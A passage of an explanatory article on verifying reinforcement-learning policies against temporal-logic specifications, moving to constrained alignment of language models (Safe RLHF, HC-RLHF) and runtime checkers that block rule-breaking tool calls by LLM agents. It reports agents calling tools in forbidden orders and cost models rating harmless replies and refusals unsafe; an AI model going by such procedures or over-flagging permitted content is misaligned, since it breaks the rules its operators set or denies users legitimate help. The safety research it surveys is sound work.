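| Method | LetterWorld, familiar | LetterWorld, unfamiliar | ZoneEnv, familiar | ZoneEnv, unfamiliar | Arm, familiar | Arm, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
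| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GCRL-LTL searches the automaton heuristically for a sequence of subgoals, and RAD-embeddings pretrains an encoder for whole automata. Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to formulas with new automaton structures or longer sequences than those in the training set. One of the longer test formulas requires five letters in order and forbids another letter at three of the stages. The method that encodes the entire remaining formula lost almost all of its performance, and the method that uses only the current subgoal lost the least.

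Although GenZ-LTL considers only one subgoal at a time, its successful runs on unfamiliar LetterWorld formulas averaged 13.1 steps, against 14.3 for DeepLTL. These averages exclude failed runs, so they don't compare the two methods on exactly the same tasks. In a separate LetterWorld test, every method took longer routes than the shortest possible.

Infinite tasks were harder for most methods. Guo and colleagues used three kinds, each with regions that the robot must never enter. A *response* task requires a visit to one region to be followed by a visit to another, a *repetition* task requires the robot to return to several regions forever, and a *persistence* task requires it to settle in one. These are the shares of runs that broke the safety rule:

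| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| LetterWorld, repetition | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| ZoneEnv, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| ZoneEnv, repetition | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| Arm, response | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Arm, repetition | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Arm, persistence | 18% | 3% | 0% |

GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL avoid forbidden regions by comparing a value estimate with a threshold, and the right threshold may differ between formulas. GenZ-LTL is the only one of the three that models the safety constraint explicitly, which probably explains much of its lead.

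Even GenZ-LTL's low violation rates apply only up to the maximum length of a test run, and a constant risk per step would raise them in longer runs. An inactive policy can also have a violation rate of zero. On the arm's persistence task, GenZ-LTL never entered a forbidden region, but it averaged only one visit to an accepting state per run. A gripper that stayed in its target region would visit accepting states repeatedly.

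Guo and colleagues also tested several robots together, each using a policy trained for a single robot. On tasks where the robots had to meet in the same region, GCRL-LTL succeeded 44% of the time, DeepLTL 51% and GenZ-LTL 69%.

### What repeated tests can establish

A success rate from test runs can support a statistical guarantee, whatever kind of policy produced the runs. The calculation is the same as for the door that might never open. A policy that fails with probability q gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and we need enough runs to push this under 5%:

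| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| Succeeds at least 99% of the time | 299 |
| Succeeds at least 99.9% of the time | 2,995 |
| Succeeds at least 99.9999% of the time | about 3 million |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the number of states. The engineer does not need a model of the environment either, only a way to run the policy in it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classes such sampling among the probabilistic methods, which give up certainty to handle larger systems.

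The guarantee covers only the conditions of the test. If the robot starts each test at a random place on a dry floor, the result is an average over those places and does not cover a wet floor or the worst starting point.

The engineer also has to settle on a policy before testing it. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs. If the engineer tests 20 such policies and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, so any policy chosen this way needs a fresh test.

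Random tests rarely find failures that happen once in a million runs. Falsification instead searches for starting states or disturbances that make the policy violate its specification. Manganaris and colleagues note that this is an effective way to find bugs, but that finding none doesn't prove the policy meets its specification.

### One decision or the whole loop

A proof about a trained policy can cover a single decision or the whole sequence of decisions. Checking a single decision is easier, and Marzari and colleagues call it step-wise verification. In their example, an obstacle stands directly in front of a robot that can go forward, left or right. The engineer specifies a range around each laser reading to allow for noise, then checks whether any combination of readings within those ranges makes "forward" the highest-scoring action.

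A checker can settle the question by pushing the ranges through the network layer by layer. If the score for "forward" must lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and the score for "left" between 0.6 and 0.9, the robot never goes forward for any of the infinitely many readings. If the score ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones. The checker then splits the readings into smaller regions and repeats the calculation for each. Deciding the question exactly is NP-hard, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially.

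A related method maps the inputs for which the policy chooses an unsafe action, which helps engineers retrain it on those inputs. In one aircraft collision-avoidance test that Marzari and colleagues report, mapping the unsafe inputs exactly took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method covered about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

A policy can pass a safety test at every step and still produce an unsafe run. In the shielding example, a courier moving at speed 3, three squares from the hazard zone, enters the zone even if it brakes at every step. Every decision on the way passes the test "brake when the zone is near", but the courier was already going too fast when it got that close. Checking the network alone cannot reveal this mistake, because the consequences of its decisions depend on how the courier moves.

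Multi-step verification examines the policy and its environment together, as a closed loop. One approach starts from the set of possible starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess builds up, so after many steps the set may include the hazard zone even if the robot could never get there. For LTL formulas, the checker must also track the automaton, which makes the problem larger. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for this kind of verification.

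Recurrent networks and transformers add further difficulty. A recurrent policy acts on an internal memory, and it is hard to determine which memory states can occur. Many checkers rely on the network being piecewise linear, but transformers contain operations that are not.

### A certificate that the robot will arrive safely

Instead of following sets of states forward in time, one can look for a certificate, a function whose properties prove the result for runs of any length. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced one for tasks of the form "reach the target and avoid the unsafe states until then". The function V gives every state a number that is never negative. To prove that the policy succeeds with probability at least p, V has to meet three more conditions:

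- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, which is 100 for p = 0.99.
- From every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount ε.

Suppose the courier starts in a corridor, two squares from its goal and three squares from a hazard at the other end. Its policy always heads for the goal, but the robot moves the wrong way with probability 0.1. Let V be multiplied by 5 with each square away from the goal:

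| Squares from the goal | 0 (goal) | 1 | 2 (start) | 3 | 4 | 5 (hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Expected V after one step | | 0.136 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 17 | |

At the start, for example, V is 1 and its expected next value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68. V falls in expectation from every square between the goal and the hazard, by at least 0.064. Since V starts at 1 and is above 100 at the hazard, the courier reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.99.

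The proof relies on V being a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never above its current value. A gambler's money behaves this way if every game loses money on average. If she starts with £1 and can't go into debt, her chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1%, since otherwise her expected money would be more than £1 at some point. For the same reason, V climbs from 1 to 100 in at most 1% of runs, and the robot can't enter an unsafe state without such a climb.

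We still need to show that the robot doesn't stay in the corridor forever. V starts at 1, falls by at least ε per step on average, and cannot go below 0, so it can keep falling for at most 1/ε steps on average, about 16 in this example. With probability 1, the robot reaches the goal or V reaches 100, and the probability that V reaches 100 is at most 1%.

A valid certificate can understate a policy's success rate. The courier's true success rate is 99.86%. Multiplying V by 8 per square instead of 5 would prove 99.8%. With 9, the third condition would fail because the expected value would stay level. So if a search finds no certificate, the policy may still be safe.

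### Finding a certificate for a network

For a neural policy in a continuous space, nobody can write V down by hand. Žikelić and colleagues use a second neural network for V and alternate between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts V, and usually the policy too, to meet the conditions at sample states. The verifier checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds states where they fail, the learner then trains on those states.

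The verifier can only check a finite grid of points, so it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, to cover the states in between. Suppose the expected fall in V can change by at most K per unit of distance, and every state lies within τ of a grid point. If the expected fall is more than τK at every grid point, V is expected to fall at every state. K combines the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the robot's dynamics, so a large constant for any of them requires a finer grid.

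With networks of two hidden layers, the method proved success probabilities of 93.3% on a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% on a pendulum and 90.4% on a collision-avoidance task. The policies had already been trained with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for unsafe states. In another experiment, Žikelić and colleagues trained the policies less in this way and then held them fixed, and the search found no certificate for any of the three. When the learner could also change the policy, the method proved 96.7% on the simple system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum. In the two successful cases, the method repaired the policy until it could prove a guarantee, which is useful but differs from verifying the policy that reinforcement learning produced.

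Guaranteeing a higher probability requires a much steeper V. For 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 to a million between the start and the nearest unsafe state. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to climb from 0 to about 14. They also calculate tighter limits on how fast each network's output can change, and refine the grid only where necessary.

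These changes made it possible to prove a 99.9999% probability of success on four two-dimensional tasks, in under three minutes on average. Testing alone would take about 3 million successful runs to support the same figure. The certificate also covers every starting state and runs of any length, which a finite set of tests can't do.

The number of state dimensions remains the main obstacle. Badings and colleagues again proved 99.9999% on one three-dimensional task, but at most 99.99% on another. On a four-dimensional task, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four. With 16 laser distances it would have 10³², far too many for this method to handle the robots in ZoneEnv.

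### Certificates for other formulas

Many formulas require more than reaching a target once. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) adds the requirement to stay in the target region after reaching it, for systems that evolve in continuous time. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gives the first certificate for all omega-regular requirements, and so for all of LTL, but only for policies that satisfy them with probability 1.

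It uses an automaton whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (A, B). For each pair, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. Suppose the courier robot must eventually deliver every coffee ordered and can take only one order at a time. Then A contains the states with an open order, and B contains the states where the robot has just delivered.

The certificate W must fall on average by at least ε in A and not rise on average in states outside A and B, but it may jump to any value after a visit to B. If a delivery never takes more than 60 steps on average, W can be 60 while the robot is idle, the expected number of steps until delivery while an order is open, and 0 on delivery. Because W falls on average while an order is open and can rise on average only after a delivery, the robot cannot spend infinitely many steps with an open order unless it also delivers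 infinitely often.

A policy often cannot satisfy its specification with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a point that starts between 2 and 3 on a line and drifts left in random steps. The point must return to the region at or below 0 infinitely often, but it gets stuck permanently if it ever passes 100. Passing 100 is very unlikely but possible, so no certificate for probability 1 can exist. The paper's certificate instead proves that the satisfaction probability is at least a chosen p. However, the search for this certificate is automatic only when polynomials describe both the controller and the system, which excludes most neural policies. The experiments used random walks.

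Abate and colleagues (2026) connect certificates with ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner that gets a reward of 1 on each delivery estimates a value that rises, on average, as the next delivery approaches. Subtracting that value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls. They prove that, with a suitable reward, this function is a valid certificate for any policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, as long as the expected wait for the next reward has a fixed upper limit. One of their two rewards requires knowing where the policy can get stuck forever, while the other depends only on the formula.

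The discount factor does not need to approach 1 here, because the aim is to check a given policy and not to find the best one. It does affect how clearly the function falls. If the expected wait is at most H steps, the guaranteed fall per step is

(1 − γ)γ^(H − 1).

For H = 50, this is about 0.006 when γ is 0.99, but only 0.00001 when γ is 0.99999. The values range up to 100 in the first case, so a network would have to estimate them very accurately for the fall to show. Abate and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing the idea on finite grid worlds, where they could calculate the values exactly.

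### The model behind the proof

These certificates all depend on a model of the environment. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the designer knows the equation for the robot's next state, a limit on how fast it changes, and the probability distribution of the noise. If the floor in the corridor example gets wet and the courier moves the wrong way with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expected value of V after the first step is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.16. V now rises on average, so it is no longer a certificate. The true success rate drops to 98.5%, below the 99% the engineer proved for the dry floor.

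The policy and the certificate have not changed, so the robot gives no sign that the proof no longer holds. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch between model and reality among the field's open problems. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of a guarantee can be recovered from an old certificate after the system changes, but someone must first notice the change. The designer could instead require the conditions to hold for every slip probability up to 0.2. In the corridor, a V that triples with each square would pass this stricter check, but it would reach only 27 at the hazard, and the guarantee would fall to about 96%.

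## Are these methods used on language models?

Researchers have applied both CMDP-style constraints and temporal logic to large language models (LLMs). For a model that answers questions, they usually limit the expected harm of its replies. For a model that acts through tools, such as a database or a booking system, they can write temporal logic rules about the order of its actions.

### Text generation as a CMDP

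An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes this as a CMDP. The state is all the text so far, and an action is the next token. The next state is that text with the new token added, and the run stops when the model generates a special end token. The LLM is the policy because it gives every possible next token a probability. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and limit.

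Unlike the courier's building, this environment has no unknown transition probabilities. The difficulty is defining the cost function. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and nobody can write a rule that picks out the harmful ones. The cost function therefore has to be learned from examples that people have judged.

The usual way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The standard assumption is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

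1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of people prefer A. The LLM then trains to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. RLHF usually treats a whole reply as one action, so "expected cost" here means the average cost per reply.

### Safe RLHF

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scored them separately instead of combining them into a single score. Crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model,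 which should give harmful replies a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

Ideally, no reply would have a cost above 0. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that this is hard to enforce with a neural network, because it covers every reply the model could possibly give. Dai and colleagues therefore require only that

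average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number they choose. With d = 0, nine replies that cost −1 each make up for one that costs 9. A Lagrange multiplier, adjusted during training, sets the weight of the cost against the reward.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, and ran three rounds of training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted multiplier.

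Asking separate questions also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The cost model's training labels therefore still contained a lot of disagreement. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched the human safety label for 86% of test replies and correctly picked the more harmful reply in 70% of pairs.

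### Errors in the cost model and a different penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the cost model's errors were reactions to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply is that this isn't realistic without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model rated this reply unsafe. It also rated a refusal unsafe because the refusal called the requested activity "dangerous and unethical".

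Pandit and colleagues also blame the rankings. Even if both replies in a pair are safe, training pushes their scores apart, which can move the worse reply's score above 0. They argue that the rankings outweigh the safety labels because five replies give ten pairs but only five labels. But Dai and colleagues' formula includes both replies' labels for every pair, so the imbalance is smaller than that count suggests.

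Pandit and colleagues' own cost model learns from safety labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. That agreement depends on their definition of an unsafe reply, which is one containing anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. Other people could reasonably define unsafe replies differently, and would then train a different cost model.

They also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

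average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0).

The courier's choice between two routes shows why this can work where a fixed penalty fails. With λ = 7, crossing the hazard zone carries no penalty until the robot reaches the limit of taking the fast route 30% of the time. Beyond that, each crossing gains 6 but incurs a penalty of 7, so the robot does best by taking the fast route exactly 30% of the time. Any λ above 6 gives the same result. For an LLM, the learner has to estimate the average cost from a sample of replies, so near the limit it may apply the penalty when it shouldn't, or fail to apply it when it should. The limit also still applies to the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Human evaluators preferred their model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons.

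Other successors reduce the training required or avoid it. Du and colleagues train two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the LLM unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. Chen and colleagues use safe and unsafe examples to learn a boundary in the network's internal representation, and adjust the representation whenever it crosses the boundary.

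### A safety test before release

Safe RLHF gives no guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. Train on the rest with a pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit τ.
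3. Run the trained model on the test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is at most τ, return the model. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The bound in step 3 comes from Student's t-test. It is the measured average plus t × s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the chosen confidence. If s is 5 and the confidence is 90%, the model passes when the measured average is at least 0.65 below the limit with 100 test prompts, or 0.10 below it with 4,000.

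The pessimism in step 2 makes the model more likely to pass. A model chosen for its results on the training prompts tends to do worse on new ones, because some of its apparent safety was due to luck.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They allowed a failure rate of 10%, but in 30 trials on the smallest model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. They then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, with one trial each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the replies to 100 prompts, and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

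The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the method will not return a model whose expected cost is above τ. The expected cost is the average score that the learned cost model gives to replies on prompts like those in the test. The probability δ allows for an unrepresentative sample of test prompts, so 90% confidence does not mean that 90% of replies are harmless. The proof assumes that the measured average follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that this mix may change after release.

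Another problem is that nothing in Chittepu and colleagues' training objective ties a score of 0 to a human verdict. They train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that provide this link in Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF. The formula for comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would therefore fit the human judgements equally well, but a model with an average cost of −2 would then fail a limit of 0. As a result, the test can establish very precisely that an average is below 0 without establishing that the replies are acceptable.

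A logical specification can also depend on incorrect labels, as when a sensor misses a spill. But the formula states which facts matter and how they combine, so a person can dispute the rule and check the labels separately. A learned cost model merges the rule and the labels into one number. If it rates the locksmith reply unsafe, developers can only add more examples, because there is no written rule to correct.

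### Temporal rules for agents that use tools

An LLM agent acts by making tool calls, each with a name and arguments, such as "get order details, order 123". The software that runs the agent can record every call and its result, so many labels for rules about these calls can come directly from the record rather than being estimated.

The rule "never send data before approval" can be written as

(not send) W approved.

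W is the "weak until" operator, which works like U except that the second event doesn't have to happen, so an agent that never gets approval and never sends anything satisfies the rule. As written, one approval also permits every later message, so a designer may want to tie each approval to a particular message.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. In one example, a shop's agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order. The written rule requires an earlier successful call to the tool that finds a customer by email, and the customer found must own the order. The labels come from the record of calls and from read-only queries to the shop's database. For approvals, Kamath and colleagues add a tool whose only effect is to record that the user has agreed, so Agent-C checks this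 record rather than the conversation.

Before each call, a solver checks whether the run could still satisfy all the rules if the call went ahead. If not, the LLM has to generate a different call. Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and follows the rules.

| Model and setting | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Task success, without | Task success, with |
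|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% is expected because the system never carries out a call that the rules forbid, so the task results are more informative. Blocking calls did not make the agents less useful, although part of the gain in success arises because completed tasks that broke a rule don't count as successes. On the airline tasks, even the best agents failed more than half the time, though they followed every rule. With Qwen3-32B, the checks made each task take about 44% longer.

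### Telling the agent what to do next

Like the courier's shield, a system that only blocks calls cannot make the agent finish its task. An agent may try the same forbidden call again and again. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore add advice. In their main example, a company manual for booking business trips says to check the distance first, never to fly less than 500 km, and to book business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat left. The first two rules become

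(not (train or flight)) W distance checked

G(short distance implies G not flight).

An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies both formulas, so a third, F(train booked or flight booked), requires a successful booking. MENTOR applies these formulas to each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. The rule about business class depends on the arguments of a call, so a solver checks it separately.

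As in shielding, a program turns the formulas into a game and marks the calls that would break a rule and those that would bring the task closer to completion. If the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, up to a preset number of calls. When the designers have access to the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can also rule out tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and make useful ones more likely.

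An LLM translates the manual into formulas once. During each task, a second LLM, the labeller, reads the user's request and any tool results and assigns labels from a short list, such as "500 km or more". These labels are less certain than those from a call record because the labeller has to interpret ordinary language. Anand and colleagues found that open-weight models were poor labellers until they fine-tuned one for the job.

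An agent succeeds on a task only if it passes the compliance check in all five attempts. An agent that passes 90% of the time would therefore succeed on only 59% of tasks. The table shows results for two small commercial models in four settings from one benchmark.

| Setting | GPT-5.4 mini, alone | GPT-5.4 mini, with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, alone | Haiku 4.5, with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
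| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 percentage points, so the three-point gain for Haiku 4.5 in retail could be chance. Weaker models sometimes gained much more. Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks from another benchmark. The benchmarks have their own compliance checks, so mistakes in MENTOR's formulas or labels can lower these scores. MENTOR controls only tool calls, so its rules do not cover what the agent writes to a user.

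### Training on the rules

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal rules as a training reward as well as a check. The rules are LTLf formulas that can also refer to values in the record, for example "the agent later closes every file it opens". Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weighted share of rules it satisfies. A run that breaks one rule out of many still earns most of the reward, so the learner gets more guidance than a single true-or-false result would give.

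They measured compliance on artificial tasks with simple arithmetic tools, where the agent had to make between 2 and 50 calls in the right pattern. Agents often got the answer right but the procedure wrong, or the reverse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94% of the time with an average compliance score of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 but was correct only 43% of the time. Most violations were calls in the wrong order.

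Compliance rose for five of seven models when the system blocked a call that broke a rule and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models complied less under this version than with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

Elkoussy and Perez then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 simpler tasks. On the full benchmark, its accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. On patterns it had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 8% to 46%. But the compliance score made up only half of the reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution, so the experiment does not show how much the temporal rules contributed on their own.

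## Where do the formulas and labels come from, and are they right?

MENTOR uses one language model to turn a company manual into formulas and another to label each request. If either makes a mistake, the system enforces the wrong rule. The courier robot has the same weakness. Somebody has to write its formula and build its hazard detector, and training optimises for whatever they supplied.

### How well people write temporal logic

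*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the mistakes people make with LTL. Two of the researchers had attended a robot planning talk that made an error when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team first used 90 students to find questions that people often get wrong, then gave a selection of these to three more groups, all with some knowledge of LTL. The questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

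| Group | Wrong formula for an English sentence | Wrong English for a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing a specification is therefore harder than reading one, at least for short formulas.

The most common error in the written formulas was a missing G. For the courier, it would give

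F(coffee and F mail) and not hazard.

Without the G, "not hazard" applies only to step 0. A robot that starts in a safe corridor meets this condition before it moves and can then drive through the hazard zone any number of times. If the shortest route crosses the zone, a learner with a discounted reward will take it.

Another error is harder to spot. Suppose the courier should visit the mail room at exactly one step. The formula F(mail and X G not mail) describes a visit with no visits after it, but "eventually" can refer to the last of ten visits, so the formula only requires that the visits stop. The correct version is (not mail) U (mail and X G not mail). Both students and researchers made this mistake in a question about a light that should be on at exactly one step.

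Many people, including nine of the eleven students in the last group, also forgot that "x U y" requires y to happen eventually. The participants had no software to show them which runs a formula allows. Such software might have helped them catch some of these errors.

Specialists have trouble too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested 24 people, most of them attending a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics such as LTLf. About 34% of the formulas the participants wrote were wrong, as were 21% of their answers about which LTL equations still hold in LTLf. For example, "not X coffee" and "X not coffee" mean the same thing in LTL, but at the last step of a finite run, the first is true and the second is false.

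### How well people judge a specification

Researchers often describe formal specifications as interpretable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on people.

Their own experiment had 62 participants, most of whom knew little about formal methods. They saw specifications in signal temporal logic for a simulated game of capture the flag. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

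Participants were right 45% of the time on average, while random guessing would give 33%. It made no significant difference whether they saw a raw formula, a version in English words or a decision tree, so the symbols can't be the only problem. People tended to approve specifications, and they were usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. That habit would be dangerous in someone who checks safety rules, because the flaw in such a rule is typically a bad run that it permits.

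Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar were as confident when wrong as when right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether drawing examples helps people judge specifications. Participants had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. They were right 66% of the time, or 67% when software checked that their paths met the specification. A control group that didn't have to draw was right 62% of the time, and the differences were not significant. This experiment offered only two answers, so guessing would give 50%.

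### Translating English with a language model

A designer who finds LTL difficult could ask a language model to write the formula. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 447 English sentences and specified which proposition stood for which phrase. On average, 24% of the answers had the right meaning, and about half were not valid LTL. The strongest models got over 61% right when they built each formula as a Python data structure instead of writing it as text. Typical mistakes were swapping F and G, or applying an operator to too much or too little of the formula. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

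Results also depend heavily on the sentences being translated. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models that had seen only a few examples were perfect or nearly perfect on most of the requirements, but on one they often reversed the if-then. For example, the office robot's rule G(busy implies not conference) keeps it out of the conference room when the room is busy. The reversed rule, G(not conference implies busy), forces the robot to be in the room whenever the room is free and allows it in when the room is busy.

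*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that models fail more often when the correct formula is larger, has more deeply nested operators or needs a larger automaton. The length of the English sentence predicted failure less consistently. A short request with a complicated meaning can therefore be more likely to be mistranslated than a long, simple one.

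### Checking the translation

Software can easily check that a formula is valid LTL and that some runs satisfy it while others violate it. Passing these checks is little evidence that the formula has the intended meaning. The reversed conference-room rule would pass them all. In tests of the translator *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the formulas passed all such checks, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) increased the share of valid formulas produced by a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the intended meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

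To check whether a translation has the right meaning, researchers compare it with a formula they know to be correct. Danso and colleagues used a model checker, which looks for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Suppose a model translates "fetch coffee, then mail" as "F coffee and F mail". Every run that satisfies the correct formula, F(coffee and F mail), satisfies this translation. But the translation also accepts the courier's run 2, which visits the mail room before the coffee machine, so it is too weak. This method works for benchmarks, where the correct formula is known, but a designer who already had that formula wouldn't need a translation.

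The designer can still judge individual runs. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK that uses these judgments to narrow down a set of candidate formulas. PICK shows the user runs that some candidates accept and others reject. The user accepts or rejects each run, and PICK drops a candidate once it has conflicted with two of the user's answers. If no candidate remains, either none of them was right or the user's answers were inconsistent.

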